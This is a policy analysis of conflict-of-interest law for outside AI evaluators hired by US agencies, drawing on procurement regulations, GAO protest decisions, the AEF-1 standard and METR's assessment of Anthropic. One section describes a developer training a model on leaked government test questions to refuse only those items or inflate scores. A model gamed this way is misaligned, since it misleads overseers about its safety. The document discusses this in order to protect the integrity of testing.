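Good oversight makes a conflict of interest less dangerous because agency staff can catch slanted results. CAISI runs its own tests, so it can repeat some of an evaluator's automated tests and read the model's answers. It would have more trouble checking the opinion of three virologists who spent days talking with the model, unless it had its own virologists.

An agency also has to carry out the checks it plans. In 1992 OCHAMPUS wrote to Lewin-VHI that agency staff would closely scrutinize its work and that, where feasible, the firm would work "blind", without knowing whose proposal it was judging. GAO found no evidence of close scrutiny, and no part of the evaluation of Foundation's proposal was blind. The agency had first told the firm that it could not continue, but relented within about five weeks, apparently in large part because it needed the firm's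 help. Agencies that buy AI tests may feel similar pressure, since few organizations can do the work.

### Which proposed examples fit model testing

Section 3.1204(a) of the 2025 proposed rule gives nine examples of impaired objectivity. The Federal Register text describes them as aids for contracting officers and "not all inclusive," so a situation that matches none of them can still be a conflict.

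The first example concerns a contractor that reviews products or services for government approval when they are its own, an affiliate's or a competitor's. It is broader than 9.505-3 because it covers work delivered under an existing contract as well as bids. The example would apply if the Defense Department bought a model from a developer and hired the developer's subsidiary to check it. It would not directly cover an independent evaluator checking a client's model, since it doesn't mention clients' products. It also doesn't fit a test of a model that the government isn't buying.

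The drafters did include clients elsewhere. One of their examples of unfair competitive advantage is a contractor that helps an agency evaluate bids when one of its "affiliates or clients" is competing. The proposal would also let officers exclude a bidder, as a last resort, when the work could affect its clients' interests and the risk is too great to accept. The drafters may have deliberately left clients out of the first example, but that can't mean clients never matter.

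The fourth example covers a contractor that helps an agency develop policies or regulatory procedures that may later govern the contractor, or a company it consults for. An evaluator could fall under it by helping an agency write binding test requirements for the evaluator's own developer clients. The example fits work on CAISSI's guidance less well because that guidance is voluntary, although another agency could later write it into its purchasing terms. The example would not apply to testing a single model for CAISSI, because that involves no policy writing.

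The fifth example, which Congress told the drafters to include, is the McKinsey situation, where a contractor serves both a regulator and a client it regulates. The example applies even if different employees do the two jobs, though the proposal treats a conflict as more likely if the same people work on both contracts at once. It would cover an evaluator that advised the FDA on medical AI while working for a company whose AI diagnostic tool needed the agency's approval. It doesn't cover work for CAISSI, which is not a regulator.

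The sixth fits the CAISSI case best. In it, a contractor supports an agency on some subject while working for "other entities with a competing interest" in the same subject. The agency does not have to be a regulator, and the contractor does not have to own or compete with anyone. An evaluator that advises CAISSI on a model's biological risks while also working on those risks for the model's developer is working on the same subject for both.

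It is harder to settle whether the developer's interest *competes* with the government's. A developer that pays an evaluator to find dangerous flaws before release wants much the same thing as CAISI, though their interests may diverge once the evaluator finds one. The interest of a developer that pays for help arguing that its model is safe enough to release conflicts more clearly with a skeptical review. The proposal's example is a contractor that helps an agency implement a law while helping industry comply with it, which suggests that the two clients need not be open adversaries. Officers should therefore look at what the developer hired the evaluator to do.

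The ninth example would matter to evaluators that work for several governments. It covers a contractor that does national security work for a US agency and provides similar services to a foreign government with a competing or opposing interest. The officer would need to identify an issue on which the two governments' interests diverged, so work for Britain's AISI or the European AI Office would not fit the example merely because the client is foreign.

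### Hard facts and GAO's deference

To exclude a bidder over a conflict of interest, an agency needs what GAO and the courts call "hard facts" showing that the conflict exists. Suspicion isn't enough, but the agency doesn't have to prove actual bias. Bidders sometimes argue that it does, and GAO rejected that argument from the companies defending the award in *Aetna*. Once the facts establish a conflict, GAO presumes harm unless the conflict is *de minimis* or the agency has avoided or adequately mitigated it.

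For an evaluator, the relevant facts would include a signed contract with the developer, the contract's dates and value, the model it concerns, and what the evaluator has to judge for the agency. To establish a conflict, a rival would have to show more than that the evaluator shares professional or social contacts with AI companies, but would not have to show that the evaluator had altered a score.

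The 2025 proposed rule would add a version of this standard to the FAR, under which contracting officers should not disqualify a contractor on "mere innuendo and supposition," or because it could in theory act in bad faith. An evaluator could cite this provision against a rival who argued only that anyone paid by a developer will bias the results. The provision would not help much if the agency had evidence that the evaluator held a large current contract on the same model.

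GAO applied the standard when ViiNetwork, a small health technology company, protested an agency's order with Peraton under a basic ordering agreement, the type SecureBio has with NIST. ViiNetwork alleged conflicts that nothing could mitigate, but GAO dismissed that part of the protest because ViiNetwork presented no hard facts showing an actual or potential conflict. A rival protesting an award to an AI evaluator might also struggle to present hard facts, since evaluators often name their developer clients without publishing prices or dates.

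GAO defers to the contracting officer, which is an obstacle even for a protester with good facts. Fox Rothschild's *OCIs* (2025) explains that GAO reviews conflict investigations for reasonableness, so these protests are hard to win once an agency has identified and analyzed the conflict. In GAO's *Axiom Resource Management, Inc* (2007), for example, the protester argued that the Army had failed to recognize or properly mitigate a conflict in Lockheed Martin's support work for a military health program, but GAO denied the protests.

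Agencies more often lose conflict-of-interest protests because they investigated too little than because they reached the wrong conclusion. In November 2025, GAO sustained a protest by Castro & Company over a $1.8 million Federal Election Commission award for accounting support. According to Ward & Berry, the commission had not adequately investigated or documented a potential conflict. SmallGovCon's *GAO Checks the Math* notes that Castro had offered the lowest price of seven bidders but had a technical rating of only "Marginal." The award was small by federal standards and below the ceiling on SecureBio's agreement.

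An agency can also investigate a possible conflict but overlook whether the contractor would be judging its own work. Centre Law Group's *Organization Conflict of Interest Unreasonable* describes an award to Deloitte, which already worked on two of the customer's computer applications. The agency found no conflict because the new work differed from the existing work in size and scope. GAO sustained a competitor's protest. Two jobs can differ in size and scope and still require a contractor to judge on one job what it did on the other. An agency could make a similar mistake with an evaluator by noting that its contract with a developer covers cybersecurity and its government contract covers biology, without checking whether both concern the same model.

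GAO occasionally rejects a conclusion that an agency has considered and written down. Crowell & Moring's *Agency Said Awardee Fully Mitigated OCI; GAO Says* (2024) reports one such case, *A Square Group*. The work was to analyze health insurance operations under the Affordable Care Act, including the root causes of problems. The agency concluded that the winner, Cogent People, had mitigated its conflict, but GAO found that conclusion unreasonable and the risk still present. Crowell calls such decisions rarer, since most successful protests involve an agency that failed to analyze the potential conflict.

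#### What counts as an adequate inquiry

GAO's *Viderity Inc.--Costs*, issued on 1 September 2026, shows how an inquiry can fail on a simple point, though it concerned a personal conflict rather than an organizational one. Viderity protested an order that the Interior Department had placed with Bixal Solutions, alleging that one of the department's evaluators had consulted for Bixal. The contracting officer asked the evaluator, who denied it, and the department told GAO there was no conflict.

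Six days after the department filed its report, Bixal told it that the evaluator had accepted a purchase order in May 2025 to advise Bixal on the same requirement. The department then agreed to reconsider the award but resisted paying Viderity's costs, arguing that its investigation was continuing and that nobody had proved improper influence. GAO recommended payment. A reasonable inquiry would have included asking Bixal, the other party to the alleged relationship.

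GAO judged that inquiry by the same general standard it applies to organizational conflicts, so the lesson probably applies to them too. An officer with reason to doubt an evaluator's account of its clients should seek confirmation elsewhere, if possible from the developer. That may be harder than it was for the Interior Department, because Bixal was a party to the protest, while a developer whose model is being tested may have no contract with the agency and no obligation to reply.

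*Aetna* had already shown the danger of relying on the contractor alone. OCHAMPUS accepted a plan prepared by the affiliated companies' lawyer. The plan omitted the subcontract's value, about $183 million, and stated that the two affiliates shared no officers. In fact, they had the same corporate secretary, and three of the four directors were also the same. GAO found no intent to mislead, but it held that letting a firm describe and resolve its own conflict was "unreasonable on its face."

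The 2025 proposed rule would let officers rely on a bidder's disclosures unless the officers had conflicting information. That may be sensible for routine purchases, but it is in tension with *Aetna*. In AI testing, the officer can often find some independent information quickly in a developer's system cards or an evaluator's public list of funders.

### Whether ordinary fees are enough

None of these decisions concerned an AI evaluator, so a contracting officer has to reason from cases about health care, accounting and information technology. Those cases leave room for disagreement about ordinary testing fees, meaning payments at a normal price that don't depend on the result.

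The FAR's definition of a conflict supports treating developers' fees as one, because it covers organizations that are only *potentially* unable to be impartial. The hope of repeat business could make an evaluator less impartial, even if its staff are honest. GAO presumes harm from an unresolved conflict without requiring proof of bias. The licensing example in the current rule also shows that having a private client can create a conflict, because the contractor in the example neither owns the applicants nor competes with them. The proposed rule goes further and says that significant financial ties to an industry may pose an unacceptable risk, whatever mitigation the contractor offers.

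There is a good argument on the other side. GAO's usual test is whether work under one contract may impair a firm's judgment under "another government contract," as Inside Government Contracts quotes it from the 2010 decision *Serco*. The word "another" suggests that GAO had two government contracts in mind, and a developer's contract is private. The present rule on evaluation services does not mention clients. In *Aetna*, the evaluation could directly win a large subcontract for a sister company, while a developer owes its testing fee whatever CAISI learns. On this view, the only remaining incentive is the hope of future business, which is too speculative to be a hard fact. If every developer fee counted as a significant conflict, the government might also lose access to many of the people who know how to test these models.

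The *Serco* wording is the weaker part of that argument because it is GAO's summary of a type of case and cannot narrow the regulation, which refers to relationships with other persons and gives an example in which the clients are private license applicants. The point about speculation is stronger, but it depends on the facts. Future work is speculative if the evaluator only hopes that some AI company may hire it next year, but not if it has a two-year contract under which the developer orders tests of each new model.

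GAO agreed in *Aetna* that Subpart 9.5 does not support an automatic ban on companies with potential conflicts. On the better reading, a developer's fee creates a conflict when there is a definite link between what the evaluator must judge for the agency and what the developer stands to gain or lose. One small job that ended two years ago, on a model no longer in use, would rarely create that link. An officer should treat a current contract to test the same model that CAISI wants assessed as a significant potential conflict because the link is present, even if the price was ordinary and the evaluator's past reports were frank.

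Many real cases will be less clear. An evaluator might license a test set to one developer while also holding an order from CAISI to compare six developers' models. The license fee alone doesn't show that the evaluator would favor its client. The contracting officer would want to know how much of the evaluator's income comes from the license, whether the client has already trained or tuned its model on the test set, and whether CAISI plans to use the same questions in its comparison.

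## Confidential information and advantages in later contracts

An evaluator that works for both governments and developers learns things each client would want to keep from the other. CAISI might show it private test questions, information about threats, or plans for next year's testing. A developer might show it what an unreleased model can do, how the safeguards work, and how to get around them. Subpart 9.5 deals with this information mainly where it could distort competition for a contract. Otherwise, agencies and developers depend largely on the agreements they make themselves.

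| Information | Where it could go | Who could be harmed | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency's budget, plans or criteria for judging bids | Into the evaluator's own bid | Rival bidders | Rules on unequal access to information |
| An agency's private test questions or threat information | To a developer | The agency and anyone who relies on its results | Contract terms and the developer's own promises |
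| A developer's secrets, learned in government work | To a competitor, or into the evaluator's other work | The developer | An agreement under section 9.505-4 |
| A developer's secrets, learned in private work | To a competitor, or into the evaluator's other work | The developer | A nondisclosure agreement and trade-secret law |
| A developer's secrets, learned in private work | Into the evaluator's bid for a government contract | Rival bidders and the developer | For the developer, a nondisclosure agreement and trade-secret law; for rival bidders, nothing in the 2025 proposed rule on unequal access |

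### Unequal access to information

Under section 9.505, a bidder has an unfair advantage if it holds proprietary information that it got from an official without proper authorization. The same is true if it holds source selection information, such as an agency's plan for scoring bids, that competitors lack and that would help it win. GAO also applies the idea to nonpublic information that a company sees while performing one government contract and that may help it compete unfairly for another.

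A company can have this kind of conflict before it has done much work. In GAO's *MANDEX, Inc* (2023), the Navy hired Imagine One on 29 September 2022 to provide management support for a Marine Corps command and control systems program. Imagine One was also bidding to provide engineering support for the same program, with bids due on 14 October. It won the engineering order at an evaluated cost of about $58.4 million. MANDEX, which had a lower technical rating, bid about $47.4 million.

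MANDEX protested that the management job had given Imagine One access to the Navy's risk analyses, budgets and schedules. The contracting officer concluded that Imagine One had done no "substantive" work in those 15 days because it was still bringing staff on board. GAO held that the officer should have found out whether Imagine One's staff could see nonpublic information that would help the company compete. The program manager had attended a kick-off meeting while also working on the engineering bid. MANDEX pointed to slides from that meeting, which listed information systems that Imagine One could use immediately. GAO sustained the protest without finding that Imagine One had used anything it saw.

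An evaluator in its first week on a CAISI order could have the same problem if it received a login to a shared drive with plans for later tests.

#### The limit in the 2025 proposed rule

Under the 2025 proposed rule, unequal access to information would be a conflict only if the government provided the information, it was not available to all potential offerors, and having it would help an offeror win the contract. The government can provide information directly through another contract, or indirectly through a former official or another contractor's employee.

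An evaluator that hires someone from CAISI could have a conflict, depending on what the new employee knows. GAO (2018) sustained a protest in which a person who helped prepare the winning proposal had useful nonpublic information about the protester. It reached the opposite result in *Skyward IT Solutions*, according to PubKGroup, a publisher that covers government contracting. The winner had hired a former agency director who had worked on the solicitation documents, but the information had since become public or the agency had revised it.

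The proposed rule treats information from a private client differently. The Federal Register text states that a bidder can gain unequal access to information through its own market research or "private-sector business contacts" without having an organizational conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model for OpenAI and learns that the model can find kinds of software flaws that existing tests don't cover. If CAISI then invites bids to design new cyber tests, the evaluator will have a better idea than its rivals of what to test, but the rule would not treat that advantage as a conflict.

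This limit is reasonable because agencies hire evaluators for their experience, much of which comes from private work, and because the government in this example has not favored anyone by sharing its own information. But the limit makes the outcome depend on how the information reached the evaluator. If OpenAI reported the same finding to CAISI, and CAISI passed it to the evaluator during a contract, the information would come from the government and could create a conflict. When an evaluator works for both OpenAI and CAISI, a contracting officer may have trouble establishing which one supplied the information.

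The exclusion also applies only to unequal access. The evaluator's relationship with OpenAI could still impair its objectivity, and using OpenAI's secrets in a bid could breach its agreement with the company and violate trade-secret law.

An agency can remedy unequal access by giving the information to every bidder. That works for a budget or a schedule, but private test questions lose much of their value once several companies have them. An agency that has shown one evaluator its questions may instead have to rely on a firewall or exclude that evaluator from the competition.

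### How developers' secrets are protected

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks of letting evaluators examine closed models, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. The British think tank RUSI published the study with support from Google. It drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

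The danger depends partly on the type of access. An evaluator that only sends questions to a model learns much less than one that can inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A competitor could benefit from knowing an unreleased model's abilities, while a criminal would have more use for a method of defeating its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without information they need.

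#### Secrets learned in government work

FAR section 9.505-4, *Obtaining access to proprietary information*, applies when an evaluator sees a developer's proprietary information while providing advisory services to an agency. The evaluator must agree with the developer to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary, and to use it only for the purpose for which the developer provided it. The contracting officer must obtain a copy of the agreement and make sure the parties have executed it properly.

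This requirement also appears in the overhauled Part 9. *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley, 2025) directed Commerce Department contracting officers to use that version from 15 January 2026, so it applies to CAISI's purchases.

The agreement is meant to prevent the kind of misuse described in an example in Subpart 9.5. An agency hires a company to study the use of lasers in communications and plans to ask research firms to give the company proprietary information. The company must agree not to use that information when it supplies lasers to the government. Similarly, an evaluator that compared several developers' safeguards for CAISI could not use the developers' proprietary information to build its own safeguard product.

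Section 9.505-4 is not intended to protect information that a developer gives voluntarily without limits on its use, or that is available elsewhere without restriction. A developer should therefore state any limits on use before it briefs an agency's evaluator.

Some agencies also depart from the standard procedure. The Defense Department's supplement, *Obtaining access to proprietary information*, allows the owner of restricted data or software to require a nondisclosure agreement from a support contractor, but the contracting officer need not obtain a copy. NASA has waived the company-by-company agreements for contractors that support its management and administrative functions, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Obtaining access to sensitive information*.

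#### Secrets learned in private work

Section 9.505-4 does not apply when a developer hires the evaluator directly, so the developer relies on its nondisclosure agreement and trade-secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who discloses or uses its trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. The company must have taken reasonable steps to protect the information, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it. A closed model's weights and the unpublished design of its safeguards would probably qualify.

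It is harder to say who controls information about a weakness that the evaluator finds itself. The developer did not disclose the weakness, and the Act does not treat independent discovery as an improper way to learn a secret. A nondisclosure agreement should therefore specify who may use the evaluator's findings and whether the evaluator may report them to a government.

An evaluator that discovers a dangerous capability in private testing might be unable to tell CAISSI without permission. The Act protects individuals who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to officials. That protection may not help here, because a model can have a dangerous capability without anyone having broken the law.

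### Keeping government tests from developers

A developer that obtained a government's private test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model's score would then rise even if its ability had not. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer could instead train the model to refuse those questions while it still answered similar ones, and the agency would think the model was safer than it was. A developer with access to threat information could create a similar false impression by blocking only the dangers that officials already knew about.

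The rules on unequal access would help if the developer were competing for a contract. Suppose an agency plans to use a private test to choose which model to buy, and an evaluator working for the agency passes the questions to one bidder. That developer would have information obtained indirectly from the government that its competitors lacked and that would help it win. The agency could disqualify the developer if no other remedy were appropriate. But if CAISI tests a model the government isn't buying, there is no competition for these rules to protect.

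Section 9.505-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation protects companies' proprietary information, not the government's own test questions, so an agency has to protect its test through the contract. The contract can forbid the evaluator to share the questions, keep copies or reuse them in other work. A ban on reuse is especially important when an evaluator writes tests for agencies and also licenses test sets to developers.

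An agency may also be able to classify a test, if its contents meet the legal standard, or designate it as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material with its own handling rules. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the council's June 2026 proposals dropped a planned clause on identifying and reporting potentially controlled information. An agency would be wise to label its sensitive tests clearly rather than rely on evaluators to recognize them.

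An evaluator can expose an agency's test to a developer without breaking any promise. Outsiders normally reach a closed model through an interface that the developer controls, so the test questions pass through the developer's computers. The evaluator's contract with the agency does not bind the developer, so the agency needs a separate commitment from the developer not to keep the questions or train on them. Without that commitment, the agency has to run the model somewhere the developer cannot record the questions.

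### Biased ground rules

An evaluator can also gain an advantage by influencing what an agency asks bidders to do. Section 9.505-2 addresses this risk for work statements, which describe what the agency wants to buy. A contractor that helps prepare a work statement for a competition generally may not supply the services it describes. The same applies to a contractor whose material leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement. The restriction does not apply if the contractor is the only source or took part in the development and design work, or if more than one contractor helped prepare the work statement.

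Suppose CAISI pays an evaluator to write a standard for testing models' hacking skills. The evaluator recommends tests on simulated computer networks like the ones it already owns, and CAISI copies the standard into a solicitation. The evaluator may believe its method is best, but rivals would have to buy or build similar networks. Unless an exception applied, the evaluator could not win the contract to run the tests.

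#### The L-3 decision

GAO's *L-3 Services, Inc* (2009) involved a similar move from planning to bidding. Air Force Space Command wanted to consolidate the communications work it was buying for seven bases under 24 contracts. SI International, a subcontractor, supplied one employee to help plan the purchase. Army and Air Force officials agreed at the start that the planning contractors could not compete for the main contract, and the planning order included this restriction.

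In June 2006, more than a year later, the Air Force contracting officer reversed that position. General Dynamics eventually won the main contract with another division of SI as a subcontractor. General Dynamics's price was $271 million, compared with L-3's $244 million.

The officer believed there was a "clean break" between the planning phase and the later phase, in which contractors would write the work statement. But monthly reports that the officer had not considered showed that work on the statement had begun during the planning phase. GAO sustained L-3's protest because SI was in a position to skew the competition in its own favor, whether or not it meant to. GAO recommended that the Air Force exclude at least SI and investigate whether to exclude General Dynamics too.

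GAO also sustained the claim of unequal access. Nobody had kept a record of what SI's employee saw, since everyone expected SI to stay out of the competition. The employee had handled other companies' proprietary information, yet the agency produced only one nondisclosure agreement. An evaluator that helps plan a testing program and might later want to bid should ask the agency to keep a record, from the first day, of the information the evaluator sees.

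Amending a solicitation may not remove the advantage a bidder gained from earlier work. PubKGroup's *Agency Said It Had Mitigated Offeror's OCIs. The Court Begged to Differ* describes a bidder that had gained unequal access to information and influenced the ground rules through its work on a pilot program. The agency amended the past performance section of the solicitation, but the Court of Federal Claims agreed with the protesters that this was not enough.

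#### Tests, standards and compliance work

The exception for development and design work could matter in AI testing. SecureBio's agreement with NIST is for developing evaluations and benchmarks. If NIST later sought bids to run a benchmark that SecureBio had created, SecureBio could argue that the exception allowed it to compete, even if it had helped write the work statement. A rival could reply that a set of test questions is more like a specification than a newly developed system. SecureBio's argument would be stronger if creating the benchmark had required original research than if SecureBio had only written down an existing method.

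Suppose the evaluator that wrote CAISSI's standard then charges developers for help in meeting it. This conflict fits better under impaired objectivity than biased ground rules, because the evaluator isn't competing for a government contract. The prospect of compliance fees could affect its advice about how demanding the standard should be.

Under the proposal, a contractor's relationship with a client can still lead to biased ground rules if the contractor helps an agency plan a purchase for which the client may compete. This would apply to an evaluator that helped the Defense Department plan the purchase of a cybersecurity model while testing models for a likely bidder.

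### The ordinary advantage of an incumbent

A contractor that already does the work, known as the incumbent, usually has an advantage when the agency seeks bids again. After a year of testing for NIST, an evaluator has trained staff and knows what kind of report the agency finds useful. Under the proposed rule, this "natural advantage" is not necessarily unfair. The incumbent would have a conflict if it had also seen a rival's confidential prices or a draft plan for judging the next bids.

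GAO drew this distinction in a case involving the Department of Veterans Affairs, which PubKGroup summarizes. The protester said that the winner, InnoVet, had gained access to source selection information through its substantial involvement in the department's financial management program. GAO found that InnoVet had only the natural advantage of an incumbent.

Agencies can also overstate what an incumbent or former contractor knows. In *NikSoft Systems Corp* (2012), the Justice Department asked GAO to dismiss NikSoft's protest, arguing that the company itself had a conflict of interest. GAO refused because the department had no hard facts showing that NikSoft had unequal access to competitively useful information. An agency that wanted to keep an experienced evaluator out of a competition would likewise have to identify what information the evaluator had seen and explain how it would help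 the evaluator compete.

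## What evaluators disclose to agencies and to the public

A contracting officer can't weigh an evaluator's work for developers without knowing about it. Subpart 9.5 has no standard disclosure clause, so what a bidder must reveal depends on the agency. The public has no contract with the evaluator and relies on what evaluators and developers choose to publish. In December 2025, a group of evaluators issued AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes rules on disclosing conflicts to readers. A year later, one critic argued that those rules miss many of the conflicts that matter.

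### What agencies require now

The Commerce Department, the parent of NIST and CAISI, has long had its own conflict clause (section 1352.209-74 of its acquisition regulation). Under the clause, the contractor states that, as far as it knows, it has disclosed everything relevant about actual or potential conflicts. If it later learns of a conflict, it must immediately tell the contracting officer in writing and describe what it has done or plans to do about it. The contractor judges what is relevant, so an evaluator that licenses a test set to a developer might leave out the license because it honestly thinks the license has nothing to do with its NIST work.

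The Department of Energy's long-standing provision for advisory and assistance services (952.209-8) leaves less to the bidder's judgment. The bidder in line for the contract must describe its financial, contractual and organizational interests relating to the work, including planned interests and those from the past 12 months. It must also name any other client it served on the same subject in those 12 months and describe the services. If the department had chosen SecureBio in July 2026 to advise it on biological risks from AI, SecureBio would have had to name OpenAI, for which it had tested GPT-5.5 in April.

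### What the 2025 proposal would add

The 2025 proposed rule, which is not in force, would give all agencies a common disclosure provision, numbered 52.203-XX. According to the Federal Register notice, an offeror would have to do the following as part of its proposal:

- disclose all relevant information about any organizational conflict, including limits on future work that it has accepted under other contracts
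- disclose any professional standards that bind it and any procedures it has for preventing conflicts
- state that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, it has disclosed everything relevant
- explain how it intends to deal with any conflict, for example through a mitigation plan
- update its disclosures if the facts change

The contracting officer could also name types of clients or industry relationships that bidders must disclose. An officer buying biology tests for CAISSI might name developers of frontier models. An evaluator would then have to disclose a license it had granted to a developer, even if it considered the license harmless, and the officer could decide whether the license mattered.

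The officer needs to know the industry to use this power well. A list limited to "AI developers" might miss a cloud computing company that has invested billions of dollars in one of them, so the officer would do better to name developers, their affiliates and their major investors. The officer also has to recognize that the work could create a conflict, because otherwise the provision doesn't go into the solicitation.

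#### Conflicts that arise after award

Another proposed clause, 52.203-DD, would require a contractor to make a "prompt and full disclosure" of any new or newly discovered conflict. Suppose an evaluator starts a year of testing for CAISSI in January with no developer clients, and in May a developer hires it to test one of the models on CAISSI's list. The evaluator would have to report the new job, as well as any conflict it had overlooked in January, such as an affiliate's consulting contract.

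The officer would also write into this clause any particular clients or industries named in the solicitation. Under the clause, a newly reported conflict can, in some circumstances, lead the agency to terminate the contract. That gives an evaluator a reason not to report one, but staying silent is riskier. McKinsey paid to settle allegations that included nondisclosure.

Under a separate provision, 52.203-AA, an evaluator would have to report before bidding whether it or an affiliate had unequal access to information that could give it an unfair advantage. An evaluator that had promised a firewall to deal with an earlier conflict would also have to tick a box if it never put the firewall in place or if someone breached it.

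#### Breadth, confidentiality and deadlines

Contractors can reasonably object that these duties are broad. The proposed definition of impaired objectivity includes interests that an organization "may" have, so "all relevant information" could cover a great deal. A large consulting firm might have to search thousands of client files. A nonprofit with 30 employees has fewer files but probably no compliance department, and the drafters expect contractors to monitor constantly for new and overlooked conflicts.

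The drafters expect the rule to add little cost overall, but they acknowledge that it may have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. An evaluator that has never worked under an agency's own disclosure clause would have to set up its monitoring from scratch. Specific instructions about which clients to report would reduce that work.

Client confidentiality is a harder problem. A developer may not want anyone to know that it has an unreleased model, let alone that an outside firm is testing it for biological risks. If the evaluator's nondisclosure agreement covers the existence of the job, the evaluator can't name the client in a federal bid without permission. It could describe the client as "a frontier developer," but then the contracting officer couldn't tell whether that developer's model was among those the agency wanted to test. The evaluator can avoid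 this by negotiating an exception for confidential reports to contracting officers. If the developer refuses, the evaluator may have to forgo the bid.

The developer has less to fear from such a report than it might think, because federal law generally bars agencies from releasing a bidder's proposal under the Freedom of Information Act unless the agency has made the proposal part of the contract. Even then, the agency may be able to withhold confidential business information. As a result, the public may learn nothing from a full and honest disclosure to an agency.

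The word "prompt" leaves the timing of disclosure open to argument. A developer might first call an evaluator in March, discuss a price in April and sign a contract in May. The evaluator could argue that it had nothing to report until May. The proposed definition supports an earlier date because it includes an "incentive" to give less than impartial advice, and an evaluator close to winning a large contract has that incentive. The evaluator would be wise to report once negotiations become serious, while the officer can still reassign the work.

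### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for overseeing AI, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard's first seven authors, as listed in the bibliography of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), include Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR, and Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. People from evaluation organizations therefore helped write the rules for such organizations. They know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organizations can meet.

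Two sections of AEF-1 address conflicts of interest most directly. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, meaning the developer of the AI under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." Its more specific items include equity stakes in the evaluator held by a competitor of the developer, and evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes and criticizes these passages in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

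An evaluator with a conflict can comply with section 2.4 by disclosing it, but an evaluation fails the standard if the developer controls the evaluator, even if the evaluator discloses that control. The standard ends with a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results so that readers can compare reports.

AEF-1's bar on control and its employment question do not cover an evaluator's government clients. An evaluator that tested a developer's model while advising CAISSI on guidance for the same developer could comply with the bar and answer the question without mentioning CAISSI. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts might still apply, but the evaluator would have to recognize the government work as a conflict. AEF-1 is therefore a poor substitute for disclosure to an agency.

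#### What happens if an evaluator doesn't comply

AEF-1 is voluntary, and procurement law gives nobody a duty to enforce it. If a report leaves out an answer, readers can trust it less, and a developer or government can hire another evaluator. But the Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, urges that such conditions be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced." It cites AEF-1 as an example and links to early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

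An agency could make the standard binding on its contractors by writing it into their contracts. The 2025 proposed rule offers another route. It would require bidders to disclose the professional standards they are subject to, and contracting officers could take those standards into account. An evaluator that falsely claimed to follow AEF-1 would then have misled the government in a bid, which is more serious than leaving a box blank on its own website.

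The letter also sets conditions that go beyond section 2.2. It says that evaluators working inside frontier AI companies should not be owned or governed by such companies, "should not have other significant commercial business with them," and should refuse payment that depends on their findings. The signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not bind their employers.

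### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published one of the most detailed disclosures of this kind in November 2026, after its staff had worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to about two and a half full-time people and worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

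METR reported that it took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for AI use, mainly to analyze data. Readers need both facts because free tokens are a benefit from the company under assessment. METR used them largely to do the assessment, however, so they were closer to a loan of equipment than to a fee.

Anthropic had published its own criteria three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet the financial criterion. The operational criterion is harder for any evaluator to meet, because it can't do this kind of work unless the developer gives it access.

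#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

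METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is more useful than a general warning that some material is missing, because readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic's right was broader than the Forum's letter would allow. The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety, and would limit how long redaction could take. Anthropic's stated reason might well fit within intellectual property or public safety, but under a right to remove *any* nonpublic information, the company doesn't have to show that it does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026)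 says that agreements giving a developer too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

An evaluator can be open about its finances and staff even if the public can't check its work. AEF-1's questions about conflicts help with disclosure about finances and staff, but only the developer can make the work fully checkable by the public. CAISI might obtain the redacted evidence under its own agreement with Anthropic, but not from METR's published report.

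### Recent jobs and job offers

METR also completed the AEF-1 checklist for the assessment. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, because the evaluator didn't work for Anthropic at the time. But someone hoping for a job offer from a company has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, so a reader would want to know about the talks.

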